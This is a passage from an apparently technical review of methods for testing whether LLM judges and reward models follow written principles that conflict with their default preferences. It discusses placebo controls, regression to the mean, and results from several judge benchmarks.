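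All five models favored the broad reading overall, though to different degrees, and the leaning varied by rule. The broad reading dominated entirely on "minimize existential risks for humanity" and "support and encourage life, liberty, and personal security". Most models favored the narrow reading on a rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions and on one about being ethical and avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism. The result for the ethics rule rests on little evidence in at least one model. It was among the five rules on which Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts changed least under different interpretations, so few conversations can have counted toward that model's leaning on it.

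This experiment measures what the judge adds to a rule when nobody explains it, and a vague rule leaves the judge more room to add things. It doesn't measure a default verdict in the sense used so far, because the prompt included the rule under all three conditions.

The models often added different things. On two of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than 85% of the conversations. One of these rules requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality, recognition, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination". Yet this was also the most stable rule when Qwen2.5-32B applied it under different interpretations. The average disagreement among those interpretations never rose above 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model may therefore have a settled answer that differs from other models' answers.

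A likely reason is that most everyday conversations have nothing to do with equality. A response that helps with a spreadsheet doesn't violate the rule, but it doesn't "clearly recognize" a right to equality either. Models may differ on whether an irrelevant rule like this counts as satisfied or broken. If so, the equality rule was an accidental placebo, and a verdict under an irrelevant principle can depend heavily on the model.

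Telling all the models to use the same interpretation reduced disagreement somewhat. He and colleagues tried 12 interpretive instructions on the five rules with the most disagreement. For each rule, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models received no instruction. But for the rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, only one of the 12 instructions reduced disagreement on balance.

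### Editing the answer instead of the prompt

The methods so far keep the answers fixed and vary the prompt. Marx, in the preliminary post *Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models*, does the reverse. A reward model, like the preference model in Constitutional AI, reads an answer and returns a score. Marx rewrites the answer to fit a principle better, shows the reward model both versions without the principle, and checks whether the score rises. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and a rewritten version $y_c$, the simplest measure is the average of

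$$r(x, y_c) - r(x, y)$$

where $r$ is the score. A clear rise means that the scorer already favours what the principle asks for. No change suggests indifference, and a fall suggests that the default opposes the principle. For the facts-only principle, one would delete the recommendation from the mortgage answer and see whether the score drops. Unlike a label-change rate, this can't confuse agreement with neglect, because the scorer never sees a principle it could neglect.

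Marx started with 200 answers that human raters had rejected in Anthropic's harmlessness data, and took principles from the Collective Constitutional AI project. GPT-4o-mini criticised each answer under one principle, then rewrote it. Two small reward models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, scored the results. Scores generally rose after rewriting, and rose most for "The AI should have good qualities" and "The AI should tell the truth". The two reward models responded much alike, unsurprisingly, since one developer had trained both on the same preference data.

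Marx points out that GPT-4o-mini tends to produce well-formatted text that reward models score highly anyway. A higher score could come from this polish and not from the principle. The problem is worst for "good qualities", where the two can hardly be separated. Marx also rescales the effects so that they add up to one for each model, which lets us rank the principles but not tell whether any effect is large.

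A placebo would help here too. The same model could rewrite each answer under an irrelevant principle, producing a version $y_0$ with the polish of a rewrite but not the intended change. The average of $r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_0)$ would then be closer to the effect of the principle. Marx didn't run this control, so the results support the method more than any claim about which principles those two models embody.

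### How defaults differ between judges and datasets

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) asked several models which of two responses was better, giving them no principle and allowing them to choose neither. GPT-4o also judged the same pairs under each of 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI. The researchers then looked at the pairs where at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other. The table gives the share of these pairs where a model's choice without a principle went against the principles, leaving out pairs where the model had no preference. This share is close to a divergence rate for the whole list of principles.

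| Judge | Anthropic harmlessness data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.0% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.1% | 48.2% |

GPT-4o's row is weak evidence because GPT-4o also supplied the principle verdicts, so it was mostly agreeing with itself. The other rows measure disagreement with GPT-4o's reading of the principles, which isn't necessarily the right one, but the differences are too large to dismiss. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may agree with such principles more often. Even so, the table shows why a developer who replaces a judge has to measure the default again.

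A judge's default depends on the model, the prompt and the set of cases, and changing the cases can matter as much as changing the judge. A researcher who tested Mistral 7B only on the Anthropic data would have concluded that the 21 principles were largely redundant for it. But on the comparable pairs in the other dataset, its default went against the principles more often than not.

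## How are cases built on which the principle and the default disagree?

Once researchers know the judge's default, they collect cases where the principle requires the other verdict. A random sample contains few of these cases if the principle rarely disagrees with the default. In the politeness example, the two disagreed on only 40 of 1,000 pairs. Researchers therefore search for pairs where they disagree, write such pairs, or keep the same answers and change the principle.

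### Searching for pairs

Naturally occurring pairs of answers resemble what the judge will see in use. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test set of 1,000 such pairs, Arena-StyleConflict, in which style favours one answer but people clearly prefer the other. A judge biased towards polished formatting will often choose the wrong answer by default here. But people judged the answers overall, so their preference doesn't establish which answer any particular written principle favours.

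Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected a separate verdict for each criterion in *Multi-Crit*. Eleven models responded to prompts with images, and nine doctoral students compared pairs of responses on one criterion at a time, such as completeness or freedom from invented details. On 315 of the 425 prompts in the finished benchmark, at least two criteria favour different responses. Such a pair is useful for testing any judge with a clear default, because at least one criterion favours the response the judge would not choose by default.

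The benchmark's weakness is how its pairs were chosen. Before the human comparison, the researchers discarded every pair on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all agreed about which answer was better overall. This makes the benchmark harder, but it probably also removes the pairs on which models have their strongest shared default. If a judge follows a criterion that conflicts with a slight preference but ignores one that conflicts with a strong preference, the remaining pairs will mostly show the judge following the criterion.

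### Writing the answers

A researcher can also write a pair of answers in which one satisfies the principle and the other has a feature the judge favours. In the hard pairs of the benchmark RM-Bench, one answer is correct and concise, while the other is wrong but more detailed and better formatted. For a judge that favours length, the principle "choose the correct answer" goes against the default. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these pairs to test its own judge.

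Two answers written for comparison can easily differ in more ways than the researcher intended. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. One model rewrites an answer so that it should get the opposite verdict on a fixed criterion, while keeping the style, length and topic the same. A second model, separate from the judge, compares the two versions in both orders, and the researchers keep the pair only if this model confirms the intended verdict both times. They built these pairs to train small judges, but a test could use them too. Whoever builds the test would still have to give the wrong answer a feature the judge favors, then check that the judge does prefer that answer.

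A faulty pair of written answers can look like a mistake by the judge. In the experiment where Bagaria and colleagues reversed the answers, Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy each criterion and one to violate it. In 17.8% of the pairs, the judge passed the answer meant to fail and failed the one meant to pass. The judge was a small model and may have been wrong, but Mistral-7B may also have written some answers that didn't satisfy or violate the criterion as intended, despite a manual check.

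### Changing the principle

Reversing the principle takes little extra work because the researcher can reuse the same answers. It works badly with pass-or-fail verdicts, since an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. This may partly explain Bagaria and colleagues' results when they reversed the criteria. Of the 1,000 answers from Gemma, the judge failed 82.4% under both versions of the criterion and passed only 0.8% under both. A judge that ignored the criterion and failed nearly everything would produce this pattern, and so would a sound judge if most of the answers were irrelevant to the criterion. Comparisons in which the judge must choose one answer avoid this problem. If answer A is more polite than answer B, then B is blunter than A, so a judge that follows the principle has to switch its choice when the principle changes from politeness to bluntness.

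Researchers can also use a principle on which the judge has no preference. *DynaGuard* (2025) contains business rules such as using the phrase "leader in innovation" when discussing the company. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses stated preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and swaps the favoured side between paired conditions. With this swap, a judge that ignores the principle is right half the time, while one that follows it is right every time. But success shows only that the judge reads the principle, because there was no preference to override. The researcher also has to check that the judge is neutral. The same study also pairs list comprehensions with loops, and a model could well prefer one of them.

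The fifth method uses two acceptable answers, so the winner depends only on the criterion. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 such examples. In one, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer discusses nutrition and history, and the other discusses sales. The first wins if the criterion is about nutritional facts, and the second wins if it is about economic impact. Every pair appears with both criteria, so a judge that doesn't see the criterion can't do better than chance.

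The table compares the percentage of correct verdicts on these pairs with that on Preference Bench, an older test set that also supplies a criterion for each pair.

| Judge | Preference Bench, no criterion | Preference Bench, with criterion | Reversal pairs, no criterion | Reversal pairs, with criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 7B | 95.0 | 95.1 | 50.3 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.6 | 92.9 | 51.6 | 92.5 |
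| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4 | 86.0 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

On Preference Bench, the criterion seems to make almost no difference to Prometheus-2, a model trained to be a judge. But the reversal pairs show that it does use criteria. It scored 95% on Preference Bench because its default already agreed with the criteria there, helped by training on similar data.

The reversal pairs also give a minimum for the following rate. One of the two criteria always contradicts the default, so the divergence rate is exactly one half. If the judge were right on all the non-divergent cases, its overall accuracy would be $(1+s)/2$, where $s$ is the following rate. Any mistakes on those cases mean that $s$ must be higher, so

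$$s \geq 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

For Prometheus-2 this gives a following rate of at least 60%, and for Llama 3 70B at least 85%.

These cases are easy, though. Pitis and colleagues accepted easy cases to get labels people would agree with, and human checkers agreed with 97 of 100. The answer that wins under the nutrition criterion contains the words "from a nutritional standpoint", so a judge could find it by matching words. Both answers are acceptable, so the judge's default is probably weak.

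### Where the principle verdicts come from

To identify cases where the principle and the judge's default disagree, researchers need a principle verdict from a source other than the judge being tested. If they instead show the judge the principle and record its answers as the principle verdicts, a judge that ignores the principle will return its default on every pair. The measured divergence rate will then be zero, the same as for a judge whose default already agrees with the principle.

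Taking the verdicts from a different model helps only if the two models make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes five confident errors in which all five judges gave an answer the top score for coherence and the human label was one level lower. It recommends comparing the number of shared errors with the number expected if the judges were independent. If two judges are each independently wrong on 20% of pairs, they should both be wrong on about 4%. If they are both wrong on 15% (an invented figure), the second judge adds little.

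Human verdicts avoid this but take more work. Annotators spent 289 hours on Xiong and colleagues' benchmark. Their agreement was fairly high, with a kappa of 0.718 on open-ended tasks and 0.805 on reasoning tasks. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) used models only to establish facts. Their benchmark tests whether a model can apply different content policies to the same image. Three models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it showed nudity or a medical setting, and the researchers took the majority answer to each. A program then applied the policy's rules to those answers to produce a label. The models could misread an image, but the label did not depend on their judgment of what should be allowed. In a blind check, people agreed with the program in 88% of cases on one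 half of the benchmark and 90% on the other.

### How Yu and colleagues built RABench

RABench is a 2025 benchmark of how well judges follow unfamiliar principles, and most of its labels came from language models. Yu and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and set aside 50 for the benchmark.
2. They took prompts on chat, reasoning and safety from an existing benchmark, without its answers or labels.
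3. Ten language models each wrote an answer to every combination of prompt and principle, with instructions to follow the principle.
4. Four models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) scored the answers from 1 to 5 and ranked them. An algorithm merged the four results into one ranking.
5. Two people checked each merged ranking, and the researchers kept it only if both considered it valid.

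The result is 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

The merging algorithm starts from one model's ranking and finds the longest run of answers whose order matches the rankings of enough of the four models, for example three. A tie between two answers counts as agreement with either order. The algorithm puts the remaining answers at the end, in their order from the starting ranking, and takes the final scores from the same model. So part of each "consensus" ranking may reflect only one model's ranking.

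The two human checkers agreed with each other 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. The kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because both checkers accepted most rankings, which makes agreement by chance likely. The two figures imply chance agreement of about 74%. If both checkers accepted rankings at the same rate, that rate was about 85%.

The checkers saw a finished ranking and decided whether it was valid, so neither figure measures how often people would have produced the same ranking themselves. Suppose all four models place a well-written answer that mostly follows the principle above a plain one that follows it completely. A checker could easily accept that ranking because it looks reasonable. Xiong and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, chose the winners themselves.

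The labelling models' shared defaults could also affect their scores in other ways. All ten answers were attempts to follow the principle, and a stronger model probably both follows it better and writes a better answer in general, so the default would often agree with the principle. In the scoring prompt that Yu and colleagues print for the judges under test, the top score is for "perfect adherence + excellent quality". If the four labelling models had similar instructions, their scores mixed adherence to the principle with general quality.

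When Yu and colleagues trained and tested their own judge without any principles, it still ranked 67.4% of the pairs in RABench correctly. This suggests that the judge's default disagrees with the principle on only about a third of the benchmark. Its training labels came from a procedure similar to the one used for RABench, so it may have learned the labelling models' general preferences.

Three of the four labelling models are also among the judges that RABench evaluates. GPT-4.1 has the highest accuracy of all the judges, at 82.5%, and DeepSeek-V3 scores 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores only 72.8%, which is some evidence that the four don't all have the same preferences, though incomplete rankings could also lower its score.

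The labels are probably reliable where one answer clearly follows the principle and another doesn't. Closer pairs still need a check in which the four models rank the same answers without the principle. Where that ranking matches the consensus, people could rank the answers from scratch to find out whether the principle requires that order.

### PrincipleBench and familiar principles

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that RABench's labels come from models. As an alternative, they offer PrincipleBench, which has human labels. In each of its 487 pairs, all three annotators agreed that one answer satisfies the principle and the other doesn't. The seven principles include clarity, factual accuracy, relevance and avoiding repetition.

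These labels are more trustworthy, but the principles are ones that most judges would apply anyway. Any model trained on human preferences has probably learned to mark down incorrect information. Wang and colleagues' results show how much this matters:

| Judge | Given the principle? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible Principles, score only | Yes | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | No | 89.7% |
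| Bradley-Terry reward model | No | 89.5% |
| Flexible Principles, with reasoning | Yes | 83.8% |
| RewardAnything-8B | Yes | 73.5% |

The two reward models that never see a principle score nearly 90%. For the Bradley-Terry model, a standard reward model trained on similar data, only about 51 of the 487 pairs are divergent. Seeing the principle adds about two points overall, and on the factual accuracy pairs the Bradley-Terry model scores slightly higher than the best judge that sees the principle.

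A high score on PrincipleBench shows that a judge labels these seven qualities much as people do, which may be all a developer needs. It can't show that the judge read the principle, or that it would follow one it disagreed with. A low score is also hard to interpret. A judge could ignore every principle and still get 89%, so ignoring principles can't fully explain RewardAnything-8B's 73.5%. Part of the reason may be the scoring, which requires a judge that compares answers side by side to be right in both orders.

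### Are reversed principles a fair test?

A principle that contradicts the default can be a strange request. Pitis and colleagues tested a criterion that begins "We are seeking bad examples", under which the judge should rate poor answers higher. Few developers would want that, so a judge's failure on it may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary principles.

Reversing a safety principle causes a more serious problem. The opposite of "choose the less harmful answer" is an instruction to reward harm, which the judge's developer may have trained it to refuse. In their scoring prompt, Yu and colleagues tell the judge to put the principle above its general preferences but not to endorse harmful content. A judge that picks the harmless answer under this prompt is following instructions, but it returns the same label as a judge that never read the principle.

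This is a good reason not to treat every failure on a reversed safety principle as neglect. Divergent cases can still be a fair test, because many principles contradict a judge's habits without harming anyone. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,012 questions that go against what models learn in training, such as requests for code without comments or advice without bullet points. It tests models that write answers, but a judge could compare two working programs under the principle "choose the code without comments". Zhang and colleagues compare such instructions to the questions in an IQ test and don't claim that the instructions are useful in practice.

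Song and colleagues use harmless, realistic policies, not rules reversed for the sake of it. For example, a medical education policy would allow an anatomical image with nudity, while a family service's policy would block it. A judge that always gives this image the same verdict will be wrong under one of them. Of the 265 images, 262 are acceptable under some policies and not under others.

A researcher can also increase the opposition gradually. Yu and colleagues wrote five principles about length and accuracy:

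1. Consider only accuracy.
2. Put accuracy first, and use length to break ties.
3. Treat the two as equally important.
4. Put length first, and use accuracy to break ties.
5. Consider only length.

The series of principles was meant to show what makes a good principle, but it could also help distinguish a judge that ignores a principle from one that refuses to follow it. Given a short correct answer and a long incorrect one, a judge that ignores the principle will make the same choice under every principle in the series. A judge that follows the first four but not the fifth is evidently taking the principles into account, and may be refusing to reward false information.

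### Keeping cases where the principle and the default agree

If a test contains only divergent cases, a judge that reverses its default verdict whenever it sees a principle would get a perfect score. To catch this, the researcher also needs cases where the principle supports the default, because a judge that follows the principle will keep its verdict on those.

Song and colleagues' results show why paired cases are needed. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 61.0 on F1, a common measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms, while GPT-5.4 scored 57.8. On the half of the benchmark with the more familiar policies, the small model's F1 was 65.9, close to the 67 or so that a model would get by blocking every image if half of them should be blocked. Song and colleagues therefore also scored whether models handled both sides of a policy change on the same image. GPT-5.4 scored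 45.5 on that measure, and the small model scored 2.4.

### Choosing cases by a noisy default

Selecting divergent cases can also make a judge look more responsive to a principle than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge usually agrees with a principle on 900 of 1,000 pairs and disagrees on the other 100, but reverses its usual verdict in 5% of runs. A researcher runs it once without the principle and keeps every pair where the verdict goes against the principle. On average, the researcher keeps 95 of the 100 pairs where the judge usually disagrees with the principle, plus 45 where it usually agrees but reversed its verdict in that run.

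The researcher then adds the principle, and the judge ignores it completely. On the 45 pairs, it mostly returns to its usual verdict, which is the one the principle requires. It also slips on a few of the other 95, so about 47 of the 140 selected pairs appear to move toward the principle. The judge seems to follow the principle 34% of the time, although the true rate is zero. This is *regression to the mean*, in which cases chosen for an unusual result tend to look more ordinary the next time.

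More generally, let $q$ be the probability that the judge picks the principle's answer on a given pair when the principle is absent. If the judge ignores the principle, the apparent following rate is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-q]}$$

where the averages are over all the pairs before selection. The rate is zero only if every verdict is perfectly repeatable.

Running the judge several times reduces the problem, because the researcher can then keep only the pairs with a stable default. The data in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* would allow this, because every judge labelled each item under several prompts. But some of the variation between prompts comes from a stricter standard rather than noise, because one set of instructions tells the judge to reject any answer with a material error.

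After choosing the pairs, the researcher should also run the judge again without the principle and use only the new verdicts as the baseline. In the example, the judge would pick the answer the principle favors on about 34% of the selected pairs in this new run.

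## What do judges do when the criterion contradicts their default?

Whether a judge follows the criterion depends on the judge and on how strongly the criterion contradicts its default. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4o followed principles that went against its usual preferences, while GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly didn't. The two models had performed similarly on an ordinary test, where the principles matched their preferences.

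### Labels as given, labels flipped

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses Constitutional AI by starting with already labelled pairs of answers and looking for a short list of principles that would explain the labels. A language model proposes principles for each pair, an algorithm merges the similar ones, and the model tests how well each remaining principle predicts the labels. The best five form the constitution. The researchers then give the constitution to a judge, have it label pairs, and count how often it reproduces the original label.

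That check means little if the judge would have reproduced the labels anyway, so they also used labels that contradict the judge's default. They began with three artificial datasets of 30 pairs each and used GPT-3.5-Turbo throughout. In the aligned dataset, true, helpful and polite answers are labelled as better. The opposed dataset reverses every label on the same pairs. In the unrelated dataset, the labels follow tastes that a model shouldn't lean strongly towards or against, such as cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The table gives the share of labels the judge reproduced, averaged over six runs.

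| Dataset | Without a constitution | With the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100% | 92.2% |
| Unrelated | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Opposed | 0% | 84.4% |

Without a constitution, the judge disagreed with every label in the opposed dataset. All the pairs there are divergent, so the judge's following rate is 84.4%. No pair in the aligned dataset is divergent, so a constitution can only lower the judge's agreement with the labels.

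When Findeis and colleagues used principles without testing them first, agreement on the aligned pairs fell to 69.4% on average, with large differences between runs. A judge that ignored the constitution would have stayed near 100% on those pairs. Some of the untested principles probably favored bad answers, and the judge followed them.

These cases were very easy, though. All ten pairs about truthfulness ask for the capital of the United States, and each false answer gives an invented reason why the capital is Paris. The researchers also tested each constitution on the same pairs they derived it from. One principle for the opposed dataset is to pick the response with "incorrect details about the US capital", so the judge has little to interpret.

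AlpacaEval, a harder test, contains 648 pairs of answers, each labelled by several people. Findeis and colleagues used the majority label. In each of six runs, GPT-4o derived a constitution from 65 pairs, then GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo applied it to 65 other pairs. The researchers repeated the experiment with every label flipped, so the constitution had to explain a preference for the answers people had rejected.

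| Judge | Original labels, no constitution | Original labels, with constitution | Flipped labels, no constitution | Flipped labels, with constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% | 35.9% | 39.5% |

The results on the original labels alone don't show that either judge ignored the constitution, because there was little room for improvement. The constitution lowered GPT-4o's agreement by four points and raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's by less than three. Findeis and colleagues cite 71.0% as the best agreement with people that any judge on the AlpacaEval leaderboard had reached, and GPT-4o was already at about that level.

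On the flipped labels, GPT-4o's agreement rose by almost 40 points, so it can follow a constitution it would normally reject. The best explanation for its flat result on the original labels is therefore that the constitution was redundant. GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreement rose by less than four points on the flipped labels, which means it mostly ignored the constitution. Its equally flat result on the original labels is therefore not evidence that it uses a constitution well.

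Agreement rates don't show exactly how many labels changed. GPT-4o's rates of 72.6% and 68.5% are compatible with anything from 4% to 59% of labels changing. But GPT-4o agreed with the original labels on 68.5% of pairs under one constitution and 33.6% under the other, so its verdicts under the two must have differed on at least 35% of pairs. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 7%.

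The prompt without a constitution asked GPT-4o to rank the answers as people would, while the prompt with one told it to apply the rules and to choose at random if none applied. A judge that decided no rule ever applied would therefore have risen from 27% to 50% on the flipped labels without following any principle. Chance is the right baseline because only the part of the score above 50% is clear evidence that the judge followed the principles.

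GPT-4o met that standard in both the small experiment and a larger one with 324 test pairs, where its agreement with the flipped labels rose from 33.8% to 61.5%. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not meet it in the small experiment. In the larger one, its agreement rose from 45.8% to 54.2%, slightly above chance, so it would be too strong to say that it can't follow opposed principles at all. Two Claude 3 models, given the GPT-4o constitution that had done best in training, reached about 59% and 60%. Those results are hard to distinguish from chance because the standard error with 65 test pairs is around six points.

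It's also unclear how precisely GPT-4o applied the principles. Reversing every default verdict would have matched 72.3% of the flipped labels, not much more than the 66.4% GPT-4o did match. The best constitution for the flipped labels includes a principle to choose the response that "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic". Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles like this may push a model into an opposite role, in which it picks the worse answer even where no principle applies. GPT-4o would still be responding, though crudely, to the constitution's content, because it did nothing like this with the other constitution.

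A milder, more realistic conflict appears in the same study's experiment on PRISM, a set of conversations rated by people from many countries. The researchers derived one constitution from 30 choices by people from one region, who seemed to like concise answers, and another from 80 choices by people from a second region, whose constitutions often asked for more detail. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with the second group's choices 57.1% of the time. Agreement rose to 61.5% with that group's own constitution and fell to 37.9% with the first group's. Testing a constitution on the choices it came from can inflate agreement, but that can't explain the drop under the first group's constitution. GPT-4o evidently moved towards concise answers because the principles asked for them.

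### Reversed medical criteria

Bagaria and colleagues found reversal rates of 16.8% and 32.2% with Qwen2.5-7B, which are far below GPT-4o's results and look like neglect. Redundancy can't explain rates this low if the reversals are true opposites, but neglect isn't well established either, mainly because of how the judge performed when the criterion stayed the same.

Each pair in that part of the experiment had one answer meant to pass and one meant to fail. The judge reversed its verdict correctly on 186 of the 493 pairs and in the wrong direction on 88. It passed both answers on 107 pairs and failed both on 112, so its verdict was unchanged on 44.4% of pairs, although Bagaria and colleagues report 39.6%. Overall, the judge passed 59% of the answers meant to pass and failed 60% of those meant to fail. If its errors on the two answers were independent, a judge with that accuracy would get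 both right on about 36% of pairs. This judge did so on 37.7%.

Even with the clinicians' own criteria, this judge assessed only 60% of individual answers correctly, assuming the answers were what they were meant to be. A judge that weak will fail a reversal test whether or not it uses the criterion.

The two reversal rates also measure different things. When the answers changed, Bagaria and colleagues knew which one was supposed to pass, so they could tell a correct reversal from a wrong one. When the criterion changed, they had no independent verdict on the answer, so they counted any change as a success. A like-for-like comparison counts every change of verdict in both cases. By that measure, the judge changed its verdict on 55.6% of pairs when the answer changed, and on 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of LLaMA's when the criterion was reversed. The judge does seem to have been less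 responsive to the criterion, although the answers also differed between the two parts.

The counts for the reversed criteria have an odd pattern. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of answers the judge passed under the two versions of the criterion. If the two verdicts on an answer had nothing to do with each other, they would differ on a share

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

of the answers. For Gemma's answers the pass rates were 13.3% and 5.1%, which gives 17.0%, and the verdicts differed on 16.8%. For LLaMA's they were 28.3% and 10.1%, which gives 32.7%, and the verdicts differed on 32.2%.

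A judge that followed both a criterion and its exact opposite would change its verdict every time. One that ignored the criterion would tend to repeat its verdict, so it would change less often than the formula predicts. Qwen2.5-7B did neither, since its two verdicts on the same answer were about as related as verdicts on two different answers. A judge that followed some criteria and ignored others could also produce this result. Random variation makes the result harder to interpret, because Bagaria and colleagues list a temperature of 1.0 for all their model queries and report no repeated runs of the same prompt.

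Another result from the same study is strong evidence that the judge processed the criterion. Bagaria and colleagues trained a small text classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for guessing, was between 0.80 and 0.88 depending on which model had written the answers. Some of this predictability is legitimate. For example, a criterion that demands an exact drug dose is hard to satisfy, so "fail" is a good guess for almost any answer. But words such as "fail" and "not" were also more common in criteria the judge marked as failed, and the judge may have been reacting to them.

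The reversed criteria are the other weak point, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its supposed opposite. In the study's example, the criterion is that the answer names a suitable class of drug and the correct starting dose. If the reversal is "does not name both correctly", every answer satisfies exactly one of the two criteria. But if the reversal is "names the wrong drug or the wrong dose", an answer that names no drug fails both.

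Mistral-7B wrote the reversals, and a person checking them could reasonably accept either kind. With the second kind, even a perfect judge would often fail the same answer twice. The many double failures on Gemma's answers, and the 64.7% on LLaMA's, therefore don't prove that the judge ignored the criteria. To find out whether it did, someone would have to read each answer, decide which of the two criteria it satisfies, and count only the answers that satisfy exactly one.

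Until then, the experiment shows neither redundancy nor neglect. It's good evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 shouldn't be grading medical answers.

### Answer keys the judge knows to be false

An answer key makes the conflict much easier to isolate, because the judge only has to decide whether an answer matches it. *Judging Against the Reference* tests 13 judges on questions from four datasets, including NQ-Open (general knowledge) and SciQ (school science). For each question, the researchers prepared two keys, the original and a false replacement, and a full-sentence answer to match each. Each judge graded both answers under both keys.

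One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. When the answer key is changed from "Shere Khan" to "Bing Russell", the judge should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan". This replacement is a name picked at random from the answers to other questions. The researchers also had GPT-5 write plausible replacements, which are mistakes a person might make.

Their measure is the accuracy gap:

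$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{original key}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{replaced key}}$$

A judge that follows only the key has a gap of zero. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. Qwen-3-30B appears twice because its developer released one version that answers directly and one trained to reason first.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
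|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

A judge that ignored the key and graded from its own knowledge would be right about both answers under the original key and wrong about both under the replaced one, so its gap would be close to 100. A gap near 50 fits a judge that accepts an answer only if it matches the key *and* is true. Under a false key, no answer meets both conditions, so the judge rejects everything and is right about half of the answers. This differs from the paper's explanation, which is that judges with a large gap disregard the key.

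GPT-4o behaved much like this in the detailed results. On NQ-Open with random replacements, it accepted the true answer 94.5% of the time under the original key and only 8.3% of the time under the false one, so the key greatly affected its judgments. But it accepted the answer that matched the false key just 26.8% of the time, so it was applying the key and adding a condition of its own.

Other judges got similar gaps by making different mistakes. This table shows what they did under a random false key on SciQ. A perfect judge would score 100% in both middle columns.

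| Judge | Rejects the true answer | Accepts the answer that matches the key | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% | 48.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 91.2% | 18.3% | 44.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 24.0% | 92.7% | 40.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23.1% | 47.1% | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% | 2.3 |

The two versions of Qwen-3-4B have nearly the same gap but make almost opposite errors. The direct version rejects nearly every answer, while the reasoning version accepts nearly every answer, as if one could pass either by matching the key or by being true. Qwen-2.5-72B comes closest to ignoring the key. When the key contradicted the true answer, it still accepted the true answer 77% of the time, and it rejected the answer that matched the key more than half the time.

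GPT-5 followed the key, while Qwen-2.5-72B neglected it on a large share of the science questions. GPT-4o neglected it in only one direction. A false key could make it reject a true answer but usually couldn't make it accept a false one.

This one-sidedness may resolve an apparent disagreement with *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026). In that study, AI graders given a deliberately false solution shifted their marks towards it and gave some correct student answers almost no marks. The researchers concluded that the models defer to the reference. GPT-4o also marked down true answers when the key was false. One-sided and full deference would produce different marks only on student answers that matched the false solution, and there were probably few of those, because a student would have had to make exactly the same mistake.

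### Does a conflict with the judge's knowledge explain the failures?

*Judging Against the Reference* attributes the gap to a conflict between the key and what the judge knows. Its most direct evidence comes from a test that used the judge's own answers as the new key, on questions where those answers differed from the original key. The gap nearly vanished, which the researchers take to mean that judges grade reliably when nothing contradicts their knowledge.

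However, this condition also contains a conflict, because the researchers kept only questions on which the judge disagreed with the original key. If disagreement were enough to cause failures, accuracy should have been low under the original key and high under the new one, which the judges had supplied themselves. That would have produced a large negative gap, but accuracy was nearly identical under the two keys.

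The conditions also use different questions. For GPT-4o on NQ-Open, the condition with the agreeing key has 327 questions, and GPT-4o's own answer differed from the original key on all of them. The condition with random replacements has 1,000, and on about two thirds of those GPT-4o's answer matched the original key. (The main text says the researchers kept only questions where the judge disagreed with the original key in the random condition as well. Their own count of 1,000 questions rules that out. An appendix gives a more sensible rule, that they kept plausible replacements only if none of the 13 judges thought them correct.)

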